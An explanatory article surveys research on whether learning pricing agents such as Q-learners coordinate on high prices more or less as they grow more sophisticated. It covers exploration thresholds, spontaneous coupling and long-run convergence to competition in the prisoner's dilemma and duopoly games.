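# Do learning AI agents coordinate more or less as they become more sophisticated?

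## The question, the games and the learning rules

Firms increasingly let software that learns from its own results set prices, place bids and make trades. These programs, called learning agents, take actions, record what each one earned and shift toward those that earned more. When several of them meet in one market, each agent's earnings depend on what the others do, and the others are learning too. In simulations, learning agents have settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate. Sellers who talked to each other and agreed to charge such prices would be breaking the law in almost every country. The same tendency to cooperate would be welcome in other settings, such as the care of a shared resource.

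Researchers disagree about what happens to this tendency as the agents improve. In *Science*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) expected the "enhanced sophistication" of learning algorithms to make them more likely to discover collusive pricing rules. They reasoned that learning programs could find profitable pricing rules just as they had found winning strategies in chess and Go. A month earlier, four of the five economists had published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which a simple learning rule slowly reached high prices in a simulated market. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) takes from that paper the conjecture that more sophisticated algorithms might learn to collude sooner. Evidence that algorithms learn to collude sooner need not be evidence that they collude more often.

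Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, argued the opposite, that sophistication might increase competition. On their account, simple learners end up with high prices because they haven't explored enough to find out that undercutting pays, and a better learner would find out. Slides on this work from November 2024 quote the *Science* sentence as an implicit assumption of the field. But the opposing idea is just as old. Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated algorithms that operate batteries and attributed seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration "rather than excessive algorithmic sophistication". Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, was sceptical because real markets seemed too complex for the learning algorithms of the time, but expected that this could change.

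### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of the actions open to each player and what each player earns under every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can earn more by changing only its own action. Such an equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use a version with money. Alice and Bob each hold two dollars. Each can put them into a shared pool (cooperate) or keep them (defect). The pool grows by some factor between 1 and 2, and the two then split it equally, whoever paid in. With a factor of 1.8 the payoffs are as follows, Alice's first:

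| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| Alice defects | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Alice earns 0.2 more by defecting whatever Bob does, and the same holds for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives them 2 each, although they would get 3.6 each if both cooperated.

A price-setting duopoly, a market with two sellers who each name a price, has the same trap in it. In a simple case from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each seller sells 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the rival charges q, the most profitable reply is (12 + q)/4. The two replies agree only when both charge 4, so that is the Nash equilibrium. Restrict the sellers to prices of 4 and 5 and the table becomes:

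| | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 5 | 20, 20 | 16, 21 |
| Seller charges 4 | 21, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 5 is the cooperative choice. *Learned Collusion* (2023) notes that pricing games with two prices typically have this structure, so results about the dilemma are relevant to markets. But with fifteen prices, a seller also has choices that the dilemma leaves out, such as how far to undercut and how harshly to respond to an undercut.

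Most of the pricing experiments use a smoother demand curve called logit demand. In the standard version each unit costs 1, and a seller charging p against a rival charging q serves this share of the customers:

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − q)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. At the Nash price of about 1.473, each seller earns about 0.223 per round. At the monopoly price of about 1.925, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, each earns about 0.337.

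To compare markets with such different scales, Calvano and his co-authors use the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

A profit gain of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly. In the simple duopoly above, with all prices allowed, the monopoly price is 5.5 and earns each seller 20.25. Two sellers who both charge 5 earn 20 each, so their profit gain is (20 − 18)/(20.25 − 18), or 0.89, even though their price has risen only two thirds of the way from the competitive price of 4 to 5.5. This is because profits hardly change near the monopoly price. Some studies, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), apply the same formula to prices, so their index tends to be lower for the same behaviour.

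### Q-learning, by hand

The learning rule in most of this work is Q-learning, which dates from 1989. The learner keeps one number for each action, its Q-value, an estimate of what the action is worth in the long run. After each round it changes the number for the action it has just taken and leaves the others alone:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α × [r + δ × (highest Q) − Q(a)]

Here r is the payoff just received. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence. The discount factor δ, also below 1, is the weight on future payoffs. A learner with memory keeps a separate set of Q-values for each situation it can remember, such as each pair of prices in the last round. For this learner, "highest Q" means the highest Q-value in the situation it has just moved into.

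Suppose a memoryless seller in the two-price table has α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and currently values price 5 at 190 and price 4 at 185. Earning 20 forever is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and earning 18 forever is worth 180.

In round one, both sellers charge 5. The payoff is 20, so the new evidence is 20 + 0.9 × 190 = 191. The estimate for price 5 rises by a tenth of the difference, from 190 to 190.1.

In round two the seller tries price 4 while its rival stays at 5. The payoff is 21, the new evidence is 21 + 0.9 × 190.1 = 192.09, and the estimate for price 4 rises from 185 to about 185.71. This is a bigger step than in round one, but price 5 still has the higher estimate, so the seller goes back to it even though the undercut was profitable.

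The rival charged 5 in both rounds but earned only 16 in round two because of the other agent's experiment. If the rival began with the same numbers, this lowers its estimate for price 5 from 190.1 to about 189.8.

A seller that always picked its highest-rated price would never have made that experiment. Learners therefore face a conflict between exploration, trying actions that look inferior in order to learn about them, and exploitation, using what they have learned. The most common compromise is to pick at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. The rate may stay constant or decay. In the 2020 pricing experiment, it was e^(−βt) after t rounds. With β at 0.000004, a value the economists study closely, a learner picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

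Softmax exploration instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is the temperature. With the seller's two estimates after round two, a temperature of 5 gives price 5 a probability of about 71 percent, and a temperature of 1 gives it 99 percent. A learner can also explore without any randomness if the programmer sets all its estimates too high at the start. Each action it tries then earns less than estimated, so the learner lowers that estimate and moves on to another action.

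### Why the guarantee fails

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best way to act. The environment's rules must stay fixed, and the learner must keep trying every action in every situation.

If the rival in the pricing table charges 5 in a constant share x of rounds, the learner faces a fixed environment. Price 5 then earns the learner 16 + 4x on average, and price 4 earns 18 + 3x. Price 4 earns 2 − x more, which is at least 1 because x cannot exceed 1. A learner that samples both prices often enough will find that price 4 is better.

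If the rival is also learning, x changes over time, and the seller's two estimates may come from different periods. Suppose the seller's evidence about price 5 comes mostly from rounds in which the rival also charged 5, worth 20, and its evidence about price 4 mostly from rounds in which the rival also charged 4, worth 18. Price 5 now looks better, even though it wasn't the better reply in any round. Calvano and his co-authors note in their 2020 paper that nothing guarantees in advance that several Q-learners will settle down, or that what they settle on will be optimal, so one has to run them and check.

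Or one can do some mathematics on the average. Each update is small and partly random, and over many rounds much of the randomness cancels. Replace every update by its average and the learning process becomes a differential equation, which mathematicians call a dynamical system:

rate of change of Q(a) = α × (probability of choosing a) × [average payoff of a + δ × (highest Q) − Q(a)]

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that when updates are small and frequent, the actual random learning path stays close to the solution of such an equation over any fixed period, as long as the path avoids the points where the preferred action switches, which need separate treatment. The equation includes the probability of choosing a as a factor, so estimates of rarely chosen actions change slowly and errors in them last.

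A steady state is a point where all the rates of change are zero. Suppose both sellers rate price 4 higher and explore at a constant rate of 0.1. Each then charges 4 with probability 0.95, since half of its random picks also land on 4. Price 4 earns 18.15 on average against such a rival and price 5 earns 16.2, so the estimates settle at 181.5 for price 4 and 179.55 for price 5. Price 4 is still rated higher, as assumed, so this is a steady state. If both sellers instead rate price 5 higher, the same calculation gives 198 for price 5 and 199.05 for price 4. This contradicts the assumption, so there is no steady state in which both rate price 5 higher.

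Any lasting cooperation between such learners has to happen on the border where the two estimates are equal. Whether they reach that border and stay there can depend on where they start. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is called that outcome's basin of attraction.

### What "sophistication" can mean

There is no agreed scale of sophistication, and the experiments change quite different things under that name.

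Some studies change the amount of exploration, and expectations conflict most directly here. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) notes that earlier researchers sometimes expected more exploration to raise the risk of coordinated high prices, because it gives algorithms more chances to find them. Abada and his co-authors expect more exploration to remove the mistakes that keep prices high. Exploration also adds noise to the other seller's data, as the pair of rounds above showed.

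Others change what the learner knows about the actions it did not take. With synchronous updating, a seller revises its estimate of every price's value each round, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. This requires a model of demand, which somebody has to supply. Such a seller is better informed, but not obviously cleverer.

A further change is to give sellers memory, without which they cannot punish a rival for what it did in the last round. But memory alone may not be enough. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study learners that almost never choose an action if some other action would have earned more in nearly every past round. They prove that two such learners end up close to the competitive price in the logit duopoly, even with a finite memory. They argue that foresight, meaning accepting less now for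 more later, does make a difference, and they expect "sufficiently clever" agents to be able to collude for this reason. But agents can also cooperate without foresight. The Q-learners of Banchio and Mantegazza have no memory, so they cannot steer toward a better future situation, yet they still cooperate much of the time in a game where defection always earns more.

Agents that use neural networks usually also learn faster. A Q-learner with fifteen prices and a memory of one round has 3,375 separate estimates and updates one of them per round. When a neural network is updated on the profit from one price, its estimates for nearby prices change too, so it can learn from far fewer rounds. But the learners being compared usually differ in other ways as well. The actor-critic learner that Frick tests uses one network to choose prices and another to estimate their value, but it also explores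 differently from Q-learning, sets prices on a continuous scale and maximises average rather than discounted profit. Any of these differences could explain why it behaves differently, if it does.

An ordinary Q-learner treats its rival as part of the environment. A learner can instead try to predict the rival's moves, or work out how its own actions will change what the rival learns. Another form of sophistication is general reasoning ability, as in large language models, which can act as sellers without any training in that particular market. A language model may reason far better than a Q-learner yet barely explore, so two measures of sophistication can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

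### High prices with and without threats

Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that a reward-punishment strategy sustains. In the two-price table, such a strategy might charge 5, respond to an undercut by charging 4 for one round, and then return to 5. A rival that undercuts once, charges 4 in the punishment round and then returns to 5 earns 21 and then 18 over the first two rounds, instead of the 20 and 20 it would have earned by staying at 5. With discount factor δ, undercutting earns less than staying at 5 if 21 + 18δ is less than 20 + 20δ, which is true when δ is above one half. At the 2020 experiment's discount factor of 0.95, undercutting earns 38.1 and staying at 5 earns 39. No firm then has a reason to deviate, so the high price is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

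Seeming collusion looks like real collusion from outside because prices are high, but no threat supports those prices, and a seller who undercut them would earn more. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) names the same two routes to high prices: learned tit-for-tat (responding in kind to a rival's actions) and statistical mistakes.

Better learning should have opposite effects on seeming collusion and on high prices sustained by a working threat. Seeming collusion persists because the learners have failed to notice an available profit, so anything that makes them better at noticing should lower prices. A firm might also replace a program that misses easy money. When a working threat keeps prices high, there is no such profit to notice, and a more capable learner may find the arrangement sooner.

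So both conjectures could be right, each about a different kind of high price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) partly accept this view in *Algorithmic collusion*. They allow that smarter algorithms may avoid what they call spurious collusion, and cite faster learners that reach genuine collusion sooner. The answer then depends largely on which kind of collusion a given experiment has produced, and on what the learners do once they stop making the mistake behind spurious collusion.

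Telling the kinds apart is harder than the definitions suggest. The usual test forces one seller to cut its price and watches whether the other cuts too, but the second cut need not be a punishment. In the table, a seller whose rival has gone down to 4 earns 18 by following and 16 by staying put, so following is ordinary self-interest. Dorner therefore treats a reply as strong evidence of tacit collusion only if it costs the punisher something. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained Q-learners also cut their prices after a forced price increase, which is odd for a rule meant to deter undercutting. Knowing which algorithm the sellers use isn't enough to tell the kinds apart either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) contains proofs that Q-learning sellers can, under some conditions, keep prices high without any punishment, and that under others they respond to an undercut by dropping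 to the competitive price permanently.

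## Two memoryless learners in a prisoner's dilemma: the exploration threshold

A learner without memory cannot punish its rival, so if two such learners cooperate, the cause must be how they learn. Banchio and Mantegazza study this case in the two-dollar pool game and work out how much exploration ends the cooperation. Their learners differ in sophistication only in how often they explore.

### The pool game for any growth factor

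Alice and Bob again hold two dollars each, but the pool can now grow by any factor g between 1 and 2. If both invest, the pool of 4 grows to 4g and each takes 2g. If only Bob invests, the pool of 2 grows to 2g and each takes g, but Alice also kept her two dollars, so she ends with 2 + g. If neither invests, each ends with 2.

Against a cooperating rival, defection earns 2 + g instead of 2g. Against a defecting rival, it earns 2 instead of g. The advantage is 2 − g in both cases, so defection dominates for every g in the range, but the advantage shrinks from 0.8 at g = 1.2 to 0.2 at g = 1.8. Equivalently, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 − g and raises the other player's by g.

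In the simulations, Alice and Bob each leave the decision to a Q-learner with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor δ of 0.9. The learners play 100,000 rounds. Their estimates start above 2g/(1 − δ), the value of mutual cooperation forever, so at first each learner lowers its estimate for whichever action it takes, which leads it to try both.

At low values of g the learners settle on mutual defection. At high values they cooperate most of the time, though never steadily. In the last 500 rounds of one run with g = 1.8, cooperation usually had a higher estimated value than defection. Occasionally it fell below defection and the learners defected, but the estimated value of defection then dropped almost at once and they went back to cooperating. These memoryless learners cannot retaliate, though an outsider might take the pattern for a price war followed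 by forgiveness.

### From random rounds to a differential equation

To explain the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random learning process with its average, called the fluid approximation. They have rounds occur at random times, on average one per unit of time. They then raise the average rate to n rounds per unit of time and shrink each update to 1/n of its size.

The expected change per unit of time stays the same, since n updates of 1/n the size add up to one full update. The variance falls to roughly 1/n of its former value, because each update has 1/n² of its former variance and there are only n times as many updates. The random path therefore stays close to the averaged one. By their Theorem 1, the probability that it strays by more than any given margin goes to zero as n grows.

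The averaged equation jumps when a learner's preferred action changes, meaning the action with the higher estimate, because the preferred action determines what the learner usually plays. So each combination of preferences needs its own equations. Suppose both learners prefer cooperation. Each then cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2 and defects with probability ε/2, since half of the random picks land on each action. Write C for cooperate and D for defect. The estimates of Alice's learner then follow

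rate of change of Q(C) = α(1 − ε/2) × [(1 − ε/2)·2g + (ε/2)·g + δQ(C) − Q(C)]

rate of change of Q(D) = α(ε/2) × [(1 − ε/2)·(2 + g) + (ε/2)·2 + δQ(C) − Q(D)]

and Bob's follow the same pair. The first two terms in each bracket are the average payoff of the action against a rival who mostly cooperates. Both lines contain δQ(C) because cooperation has the highest estimate. The factors in front matter most for what follows. With ε = 0.1 they are 0.95α and 0.05α, so the learner revises its estimate of cooperation 19 times as fast as its estimate of defection.

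As in the two-price example, there is no steady state in which both learners prefer cooperation. Setting both rates of change to zero makes Q(D) larger than Q(C), here by 2 − g. The gap is the same when both learners prefer defection, so mutual defection is a steady state at every exploration rate.

That leaves the border where Q(C) = Q(D). If the equations on both sides push the estimates toward the border, the path can only slide along it. Banchio and Mantegazza handle this with Aleksei Filippov's method for equations with jumps. The motion along the border is a weighted average of the motions on the two sides, with weights chosen to keep the path on the border. The weights can be read as the shares of time in which the learners prefer cooperation and defection. Banchio and Mantegazza use the term "pseudo-steady-state" for a point on the border where this averaged motion stops. It corresponds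 to the cycles in the simulations, which shrink to a single point as the updates become infinitely small.

### How much exploration ends the cooperation

Their Proposition 1 says when such a point exists, for two learners that start with identical estimates. If the exploration rate is at or above

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

every starting point leads to mutual defection. Below that rate there is also a cooperative pseudo-steady-state, and the starting estimates decide which of the two outcomes the learners reach.

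The formula holds because neither estimate moves at the cooperative point, so both actions must have earned the same on average when the learner tried them. Defection always earns 2 − g more against the same move, so the rival must have cooperated more often when the learner cooperated than when it defected.

Suppose the learners spend half of their time both preferring cooperation and half both preferring defection. Bob's learner then cooperates in a share (1 − ε/2)² + (ε/2)² of the rounds in which Alice's cooperates, and in a share 2(ε/2)(1 − ε/2) of the rounds in which Alice's defects. The difference is (1 − ε)². A cooperating rival is worth g, so this difference adds g(1 − ε)² to the recorded advantage of cooperation, which has to make up for the 2 − g that a learner loses by cooperating. The difference is largest when the time is split equally, so if g(1 − ε)² is less than 2 − g, no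 split can make up for the loss. Solving this inequality for ε gives the threshold.

The table shows the threshold for three growth factors. It also applies the formulas of Banchio and Mantegazza to an exploration rate of 0.1.

| Growth factor g | Advantage of defecting | Exploration rate that ends cooperation | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 | Average payoff at ε = 0.1 (full cooperation) |
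|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% | 2.33 (2.4) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% | 2.92 (3.0) |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% | 3.51 (3.6) |

Studies of Q-learning in games usually set the exploration rate at 0.1 or lower. At g = 1.8, the learners would have to choose at random in two thirds of all rounds before they were certain to end up defecting, which is too often for a pricing program in long-term use.

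More exploration reduces cooperation here, as Abada and his co-authors expected, but very unevenly. At g = 1.8, tripling the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the share of time the learners prefer cooperation only from 99 to 97 percent. Just below the threshold the share is still about one half, and at the threshold it drops to zero. A firm or regulator that raised exploration a little and saw no change could wrongly conclude that exploration does not affect cooperation.

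In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for any game in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is the pool game's formula when c = 2 − g and b = g. They add that all sufficiently optimistic starting estimates lead to the cooperative point, so the high starting values in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations favoured cooperation.

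### Spontaneous coupling, step by step

The threshold says when cooperation can last but not what the learners go through round by round. Take g = 1.8 and the parameters of the simulations, and suppose both learners value cooperation at 35.1 and defection at 35.0. (If both kept preferring cooperation, its estimate would settle at 35.1.)

While both learners cooperate, a random pick makes Alice's learner defect about once in 20 rounds. Defecting usually earns it 3.8. The new evidence is 3.8 + 0.9 × 35.1 = 35.39, and the estimate for defection rises by a twentieth of the difference between this and its current value, or about 0.02. After about six such defections, or roughly 120 rounds, the estimate for defection is higher than the estimate for cooperation.

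Alice's learner now defects in nearly every round. Bob's learner still cooperates and earns 1.8 instead of 3.6, which lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating by almost 0.09 each time. After one or two such rounds, it prefers defection too.

When both defect, each earns 2. Each learner's estimate of the value of defecting then falls by nearly 0.08 per round, about four times as much as a successful experiment had raised it. After one or two rounds, it is back below the estimate for cooperating, and both learners cooperate again.

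The cycle continues because the estimate of what cooperation pays barely changes while both learners defect. In each of those rounds, Alice's learner has only a one in 20 chance of trying cooperation and finding that it pays 1.8 against a defector, and the phase is usually over before that happens. Its estimate therefore still reflects the rounds in which both cooperated. Bob's learner switches back to cooperation at nearly the same time as Alice's, so the next rounds of cooperation pay 3.6 again and seem to confirm the estimate. If Bob's learner had kept defecting for longer, Alice's would have cooperated alone, earned 1.8 repeatedly and corrected the error.

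Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two learners experiment independently, but each payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. Each learner has plenty of evidence about joint cooperation and joint defection but very little about cooperating alone.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this result collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza do, because an observer could not distinguish it from a cartel that punishes suspected cheaters. Geng and colleagues say that insufficient exploration and biased estimates sustain it, while defection remains the better action. They set it aside and look for conditions under which cooperation really is better. The two accounts agree on the mechanism. By the definition used so far, the result is seeming collusion, because neither learner has a rule for punishing the other.

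But the profit that the learners overlook is smaller than it seems, because a rival would not keep cooperating with a constant defector. Constant defection would earn about 3.7 per round while the rival cooperated, more than the 3.51 that the coupled learners average. But the rival's own learning would soon turn it to defection, and the constant defector would then earn only about 2.09. The learning rule works somewhat like a punishment, although nobody designed it as one and neither learner takes it into account.

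### Uneven learning rates

In this account, exploration matters only because it determines how fast each estimate changes. Theorem 2 of Banchio and Mantegazza generalises this to a broad class of learners, including Q-learning, that keep one score per action and raise it when the action earns more than expected from its score.

The theorem covers two identical learners of this class that play any prisoner's dilemma from identical starting scores and always choose the action with the higher score. For these learners, a cooperative pseudo-steady-state exists over a range of learning rates for the two actions. The proof first finds rates at which the pushes from the two sides of the border cancel, then shows that the state also exists at slightly different rates.

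This result establishes that a cooperative point exists for learning rates in that range. It doesn't establish whether a particular commercial program has such rates, or whether learners that have them would reach the cooperative point from where they start. It also shows that the trap isn't specific to one exploration rule. Anything that makes a learner revise its estimate of the action it favours much faster than its estimate of the alternative could have the same effect, which disappears when both estimates change at equal speed.

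Banchio and Mantegazza also found the pattern in a simulated market for search advertising. Two advertisers could bid on three keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. The programs chose only which keywords to bid on, and always bid what a click was worth to the advertiser. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy. In more than half of 50 runs both learners found it, but in 18 runs each stayed away from the other's brand keyword and in effect split the market. This doubled their expected earnings, from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. The split broke down from time to time when one advertiser discovered that the other's keyword was worth bidding on. Both then earned less and went back to the split, just as the learners in the pool game go back to cooperation.

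### Unequal learners and larger steps

Proposition 1 assumes that both learners start with the same estimates. In the averaged equations, learners that start equal stay equal, which reduces four estimates to two and makes the problem solvable. Without that assumption the system is chaotic, and two paths that start almost at the same point drift apart exponentially. In one of Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, the distance between two such paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude.

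The cooperative resting point also disappears, but cooperation continues. On a chaotic path plotted in the paper, each learner's two estimates were within about 0.1 of each other more than 90 percent of the time, so the learners stayed close to the border and kept cycling around it. The formula for the time spent cooperating also fits the paper's simulations reasonably well, although simulated learners never remain exactly equal. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works without symmetry, but weaker evidence for the exact threshold, which the paper proves only for the symmetric case.

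Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, ran a larger set of simulations of the same game, covering 8,000 combinations of the growth factor g and the two learners' exploration rates, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. As the theory predicts, coupling appeared only when exploration was not too high, and it occurred at higher exploration rates as g rose. But no coupling appeared for g below 1.4, whereas Proposition 1 allows it from about g = 1.1 at an exploration rate of 0.1.

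Conjeaud suspects that the method of detecting coupling may be partly responsible, but concludes that coupling is at least very rare at low g. Both results can be right, because the proposition is that a cooperative point exists, and that point may have a small basin of attraction. Conjeaud also drew the starting estimates at random, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza set them high. Even at g = 1.7, with both exploration rates at 0.1, Conjeaud's runs split into two groups, one coupled and one not.

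Unequal exploration makes coupling less likely. The learner that explores more learns sooner that defection earns more, and for a while it defects against a rival that is still cooperating. The rival's estimate of cooperation's value then doesn't rise enough, and both end up defecting sooner. An owner can therefore profit by making its program explore somewhat more than the other side's, as long as the extra exploration doesn't destroy the cooperation it exploits.

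Conjeaud therefore asks what happens if the owners choose the exploration rates. In the simulations, owners tend to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint payoff, so their learners cooperate less than they could. But Conjeaud proves that whenever neither owner can gain by changing its rate, both earn more than they would from mutual defection. If exploration is the only kind of sophistication the owners can choose, competition between them reduces this gain over mutual defection but doesn't eliminate it.

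The other assumption, that updates are vanishingly small, makes the threshold depend on g alone and not on the learning rate or the discount factor. Real programs learn in steps of finite size, so the learning rate can matter. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studies learners whose experimentation fades out after they have explored enough, and finds that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they cooperate or defect. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, tested Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions at fixed learning rates and found that they matched less well away from the original parameter values, because actual updates, unlike averaged ones, make the two learners' estimates drift apart.

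## Exploration that never stops: what happens in very long runs

The exploration threshold comes from equations in which every update is vanishingly small. Xu and Zhao instead keep the updates at a fixed size and let the exploration rate shrink toward zero without ever reaching it. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they prove that memoryless Q-learners then compete in the long run. In their simulations, this can take so long that a real market might never get there. Sophistication here still means how much and in what way the learners explore.

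The results cover two-player games that resemble a price war between sellers of the same product. Both players earn more at a higher common price, but either can always profit by undercutting the other by some amount. The more expensive seller gets the same low payoff however large the price difference is. The prisoner's dilemma and common auctions fit this description, but the logit duopoly doesn't, because its more expensive seller keeps some customers.

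### Stuck at any price

If the learners never explore, they eventually settle on one common price and charge it forever, and this can be any price in the range (Xu and Zhao, Proposition 1). They stay there if each learner's estimate for the common price equals the value of earning the shared payoff forever and all its other estimates are lower. In the two-price table used earlier, both sellers can stay at price 5 if each values it at 200 and values price 4 at less than 200. Neither seller ever tries undercutting to 4, although it would pay more.

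The sellers can't stay at different prices, because the more expensive one would earn the low payoff in every round and its estimate for that price would fall until it switched. They also can't cycle between cooperation and defection forever, because only experiments can restart the cycle.

The proposition matters for learners whose exploration fades out. With the decay schedule from the 2020 pricing experiment, a learner makes about 250,000 random picks in total, 98 percent of them in the first million rounds. A pair of memoryless learners on this schedule then stays at whatever common price it has reached. Xu and Zhao suggest that this is why simulated prices vary so much from run to run.

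### One experiment against two

If both learners keep exploring at a small constant rate ε, they can no longer get stuck for good, so the question is where they spend their time. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the concept of stochastic stability in 1990 to answer such questions. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends there does not shrink to zero as random moves become ever rarer. Here, a state is the full set of both learners' estimates, so two states can differ even if the learners behave identically in both.

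Xu and Zhao prove that exactly one state is stochastically stable (Theorem 1). In this Nash state, both learners take the competitive action, and each learner's estimate for any other action equals the value of trying that action once and then returning to the competitive one.

The pool game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.9 shows why. In the Nash state, each learner estimates the value of defection at 20, the discounted value of earning 2 in every round, and the value of cooperation at 1.8 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.8. If Alice's learner cooperates once by chance, it earns the expected 1.8, so its estimate for cooperation doesn't change. Bob's learner earns 3.8 in that round, which temporarily raises its estimate for defection, and both learners keep defecting.

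To escape mutual defection, both learners must cooperate by chance in the same round. Each then earns 3.6, but with a learning rate of 0.05, its estimate of cooperation's value rises by only 0.09. That is less than half the gap to 20, so one such coincidence isn't enough. Rounds in which only one learner cooperates are much more frequent, and they pull the estimate back toward 19.8 in the meantime.

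Mutual cooperation can end without any coincidence. Suppose both learners value cooperation at 36 and defection at 20. When Alice's learner tries defection, it earns 3.8 and raises its estimate for defection to 20.81. It then goes back to cooperating but keeps the higher estimate, which leaves the pair slightly closer to defection. After 86 such experiments, the estimate exceeds 36 and the learner starts to defect in nearly every round.

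If Bob's learner has not experimented in the meantime, it still values defection at only 20. It keeps cooperating and earning 1.8 for about 440 rounds, until its estimate of cooperation falls below 20, and then it defects. Alice's learner soon earns less from defecting and tries cooperation again, but cooperation now earns it only 1.8. Both of its estimates fall to near 20, with the estimate for defection still higher, so both learners end up defecting.

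In spontaneous coupling, by contrast, both learners have experimented, so they switch to defection and back almost together. The proof avoids this by using a sequence of events in which only one learner experiments. Such a sequence may be very unlikely, but it eventually happens if exploration never stops.

The theorem holds however long the sequence is. Reaching mutual defection takes some multiple of 1/ε rounds, perhaps a huge one, because the experiments can happen one at a time. Leaving it takes at least some multiple of 1/ε² rounds, because two experiments must coincide. As ε shrinks, the time needed to leave grows faster than the time needed to arrive, whatever the multiples are, so the share of time spent in mutual defection approaches 1.

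We can therefore conclude little from the proof about a program that explores in a tenth of all rounds. For that program, 1/ε is 10 and 1/ε² is only 100, so the constants that multiply them can decide the outcome. The proof also doesn't cover learners that remember the last round, which *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies.

### Why unprofitable prices look attractive

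Xu and Zhao find that, with many prices to choose from, Q-learning sellers often fail to undercut each other all the way down to the competitive price, because they overrate low prices.

Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make. Both charge 0.8 and split the market, so each earns 0.4 per round, which is worth 4 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If one seller tries a price of 0.1, it serves every customer but earns only 0.1 that round instead of 0.4. Yet the new evidence for that price is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7, although charging 0.1 forever would be worth at most 1.

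The value of 3.7 is correct for charging 0.1 once and then returning to 0.8. If the rival undercuts 0.8, the seller's estimate for that price falls, but its inflated estimate for 0.1 does not change. The seller may then switch to 0.1 as its best remaining option. Its estimate for 0.1 falls toward the true long-run value only as it keeps charging that price. Before the sellers have settled at a low price, higher prices have the better estimates again, and both sellers jump back up. This resembles an Edgeworth cycle, a run of undercutting followed by a sudden price increase.

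If prices can jump back up, it isn't obvious that the sellers ever reach competitive prices. The proof that they do relies on the fact that a learner gives up its favoured price only when that price's estimate has fallen below another one, and that its other estimates don't change while it charges that price. So even when the prices repeat, each jump back up leaves some low price with a lower estimate than before, and the inflation in the estimates slowly disappears.

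This works smoothly only if the seller whose estimates are falling doesn't explore. When both explore, new experiments with unprofitable low prices inflate the estimates again, so exploration undoes part of the effect of the undercutting it starts.

### How long competition takes to arrive

Since experiments can move the sellers toward competition or away from it, Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk. The walk has to cover L steps. Each experiment moves it forward with probability p, back with probability q, or not at all. If p and q differ, the expected number of experiments is

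L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1]

The number of experiments depends heavily on the sign of the drift, p − q. With L = 50, the formula gives 460 experiments when p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, and about 3.5 million when the two probabilities are swapped. Doubling L to 100 raises these numbers to 960 and about 245 billion.

To estimate these quantities, they simulated two sellers with 100 possible prices and an exploration rate, ε, of one in ten billion. They ran each setting 100 times, stopping each run once no single experiment could move the sellers away from the competitive price. They measured time in units of 1/ε, the average wait for an experiment, which makes the results nearly independent of the exploration rate when it is this low. The fitted random walk predicted convergence times well for parameter values outside the sample.

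The effects of the learning rate α and the discount factor δ become clearer when the Q-learning rule is split into two parts:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α(1 − δ) × [r/(1 − δ) − Q(a)] + αδ × [(highest Q) − Q(a)]

The first part moves the estimate toward the value of earning the latest payoff forever. The second part moves it toward the learner's highest estimate, whatever the action earned, and this causes the inflation. The second part is zero when the learner takes its favoured action, so it changes the estimate only when the learner experiments. A smaller α(1 − δ) makes the walk in the estimates longer. When both sellers explore at random, a larger αδ lowers the drift and eventually makes it negative.

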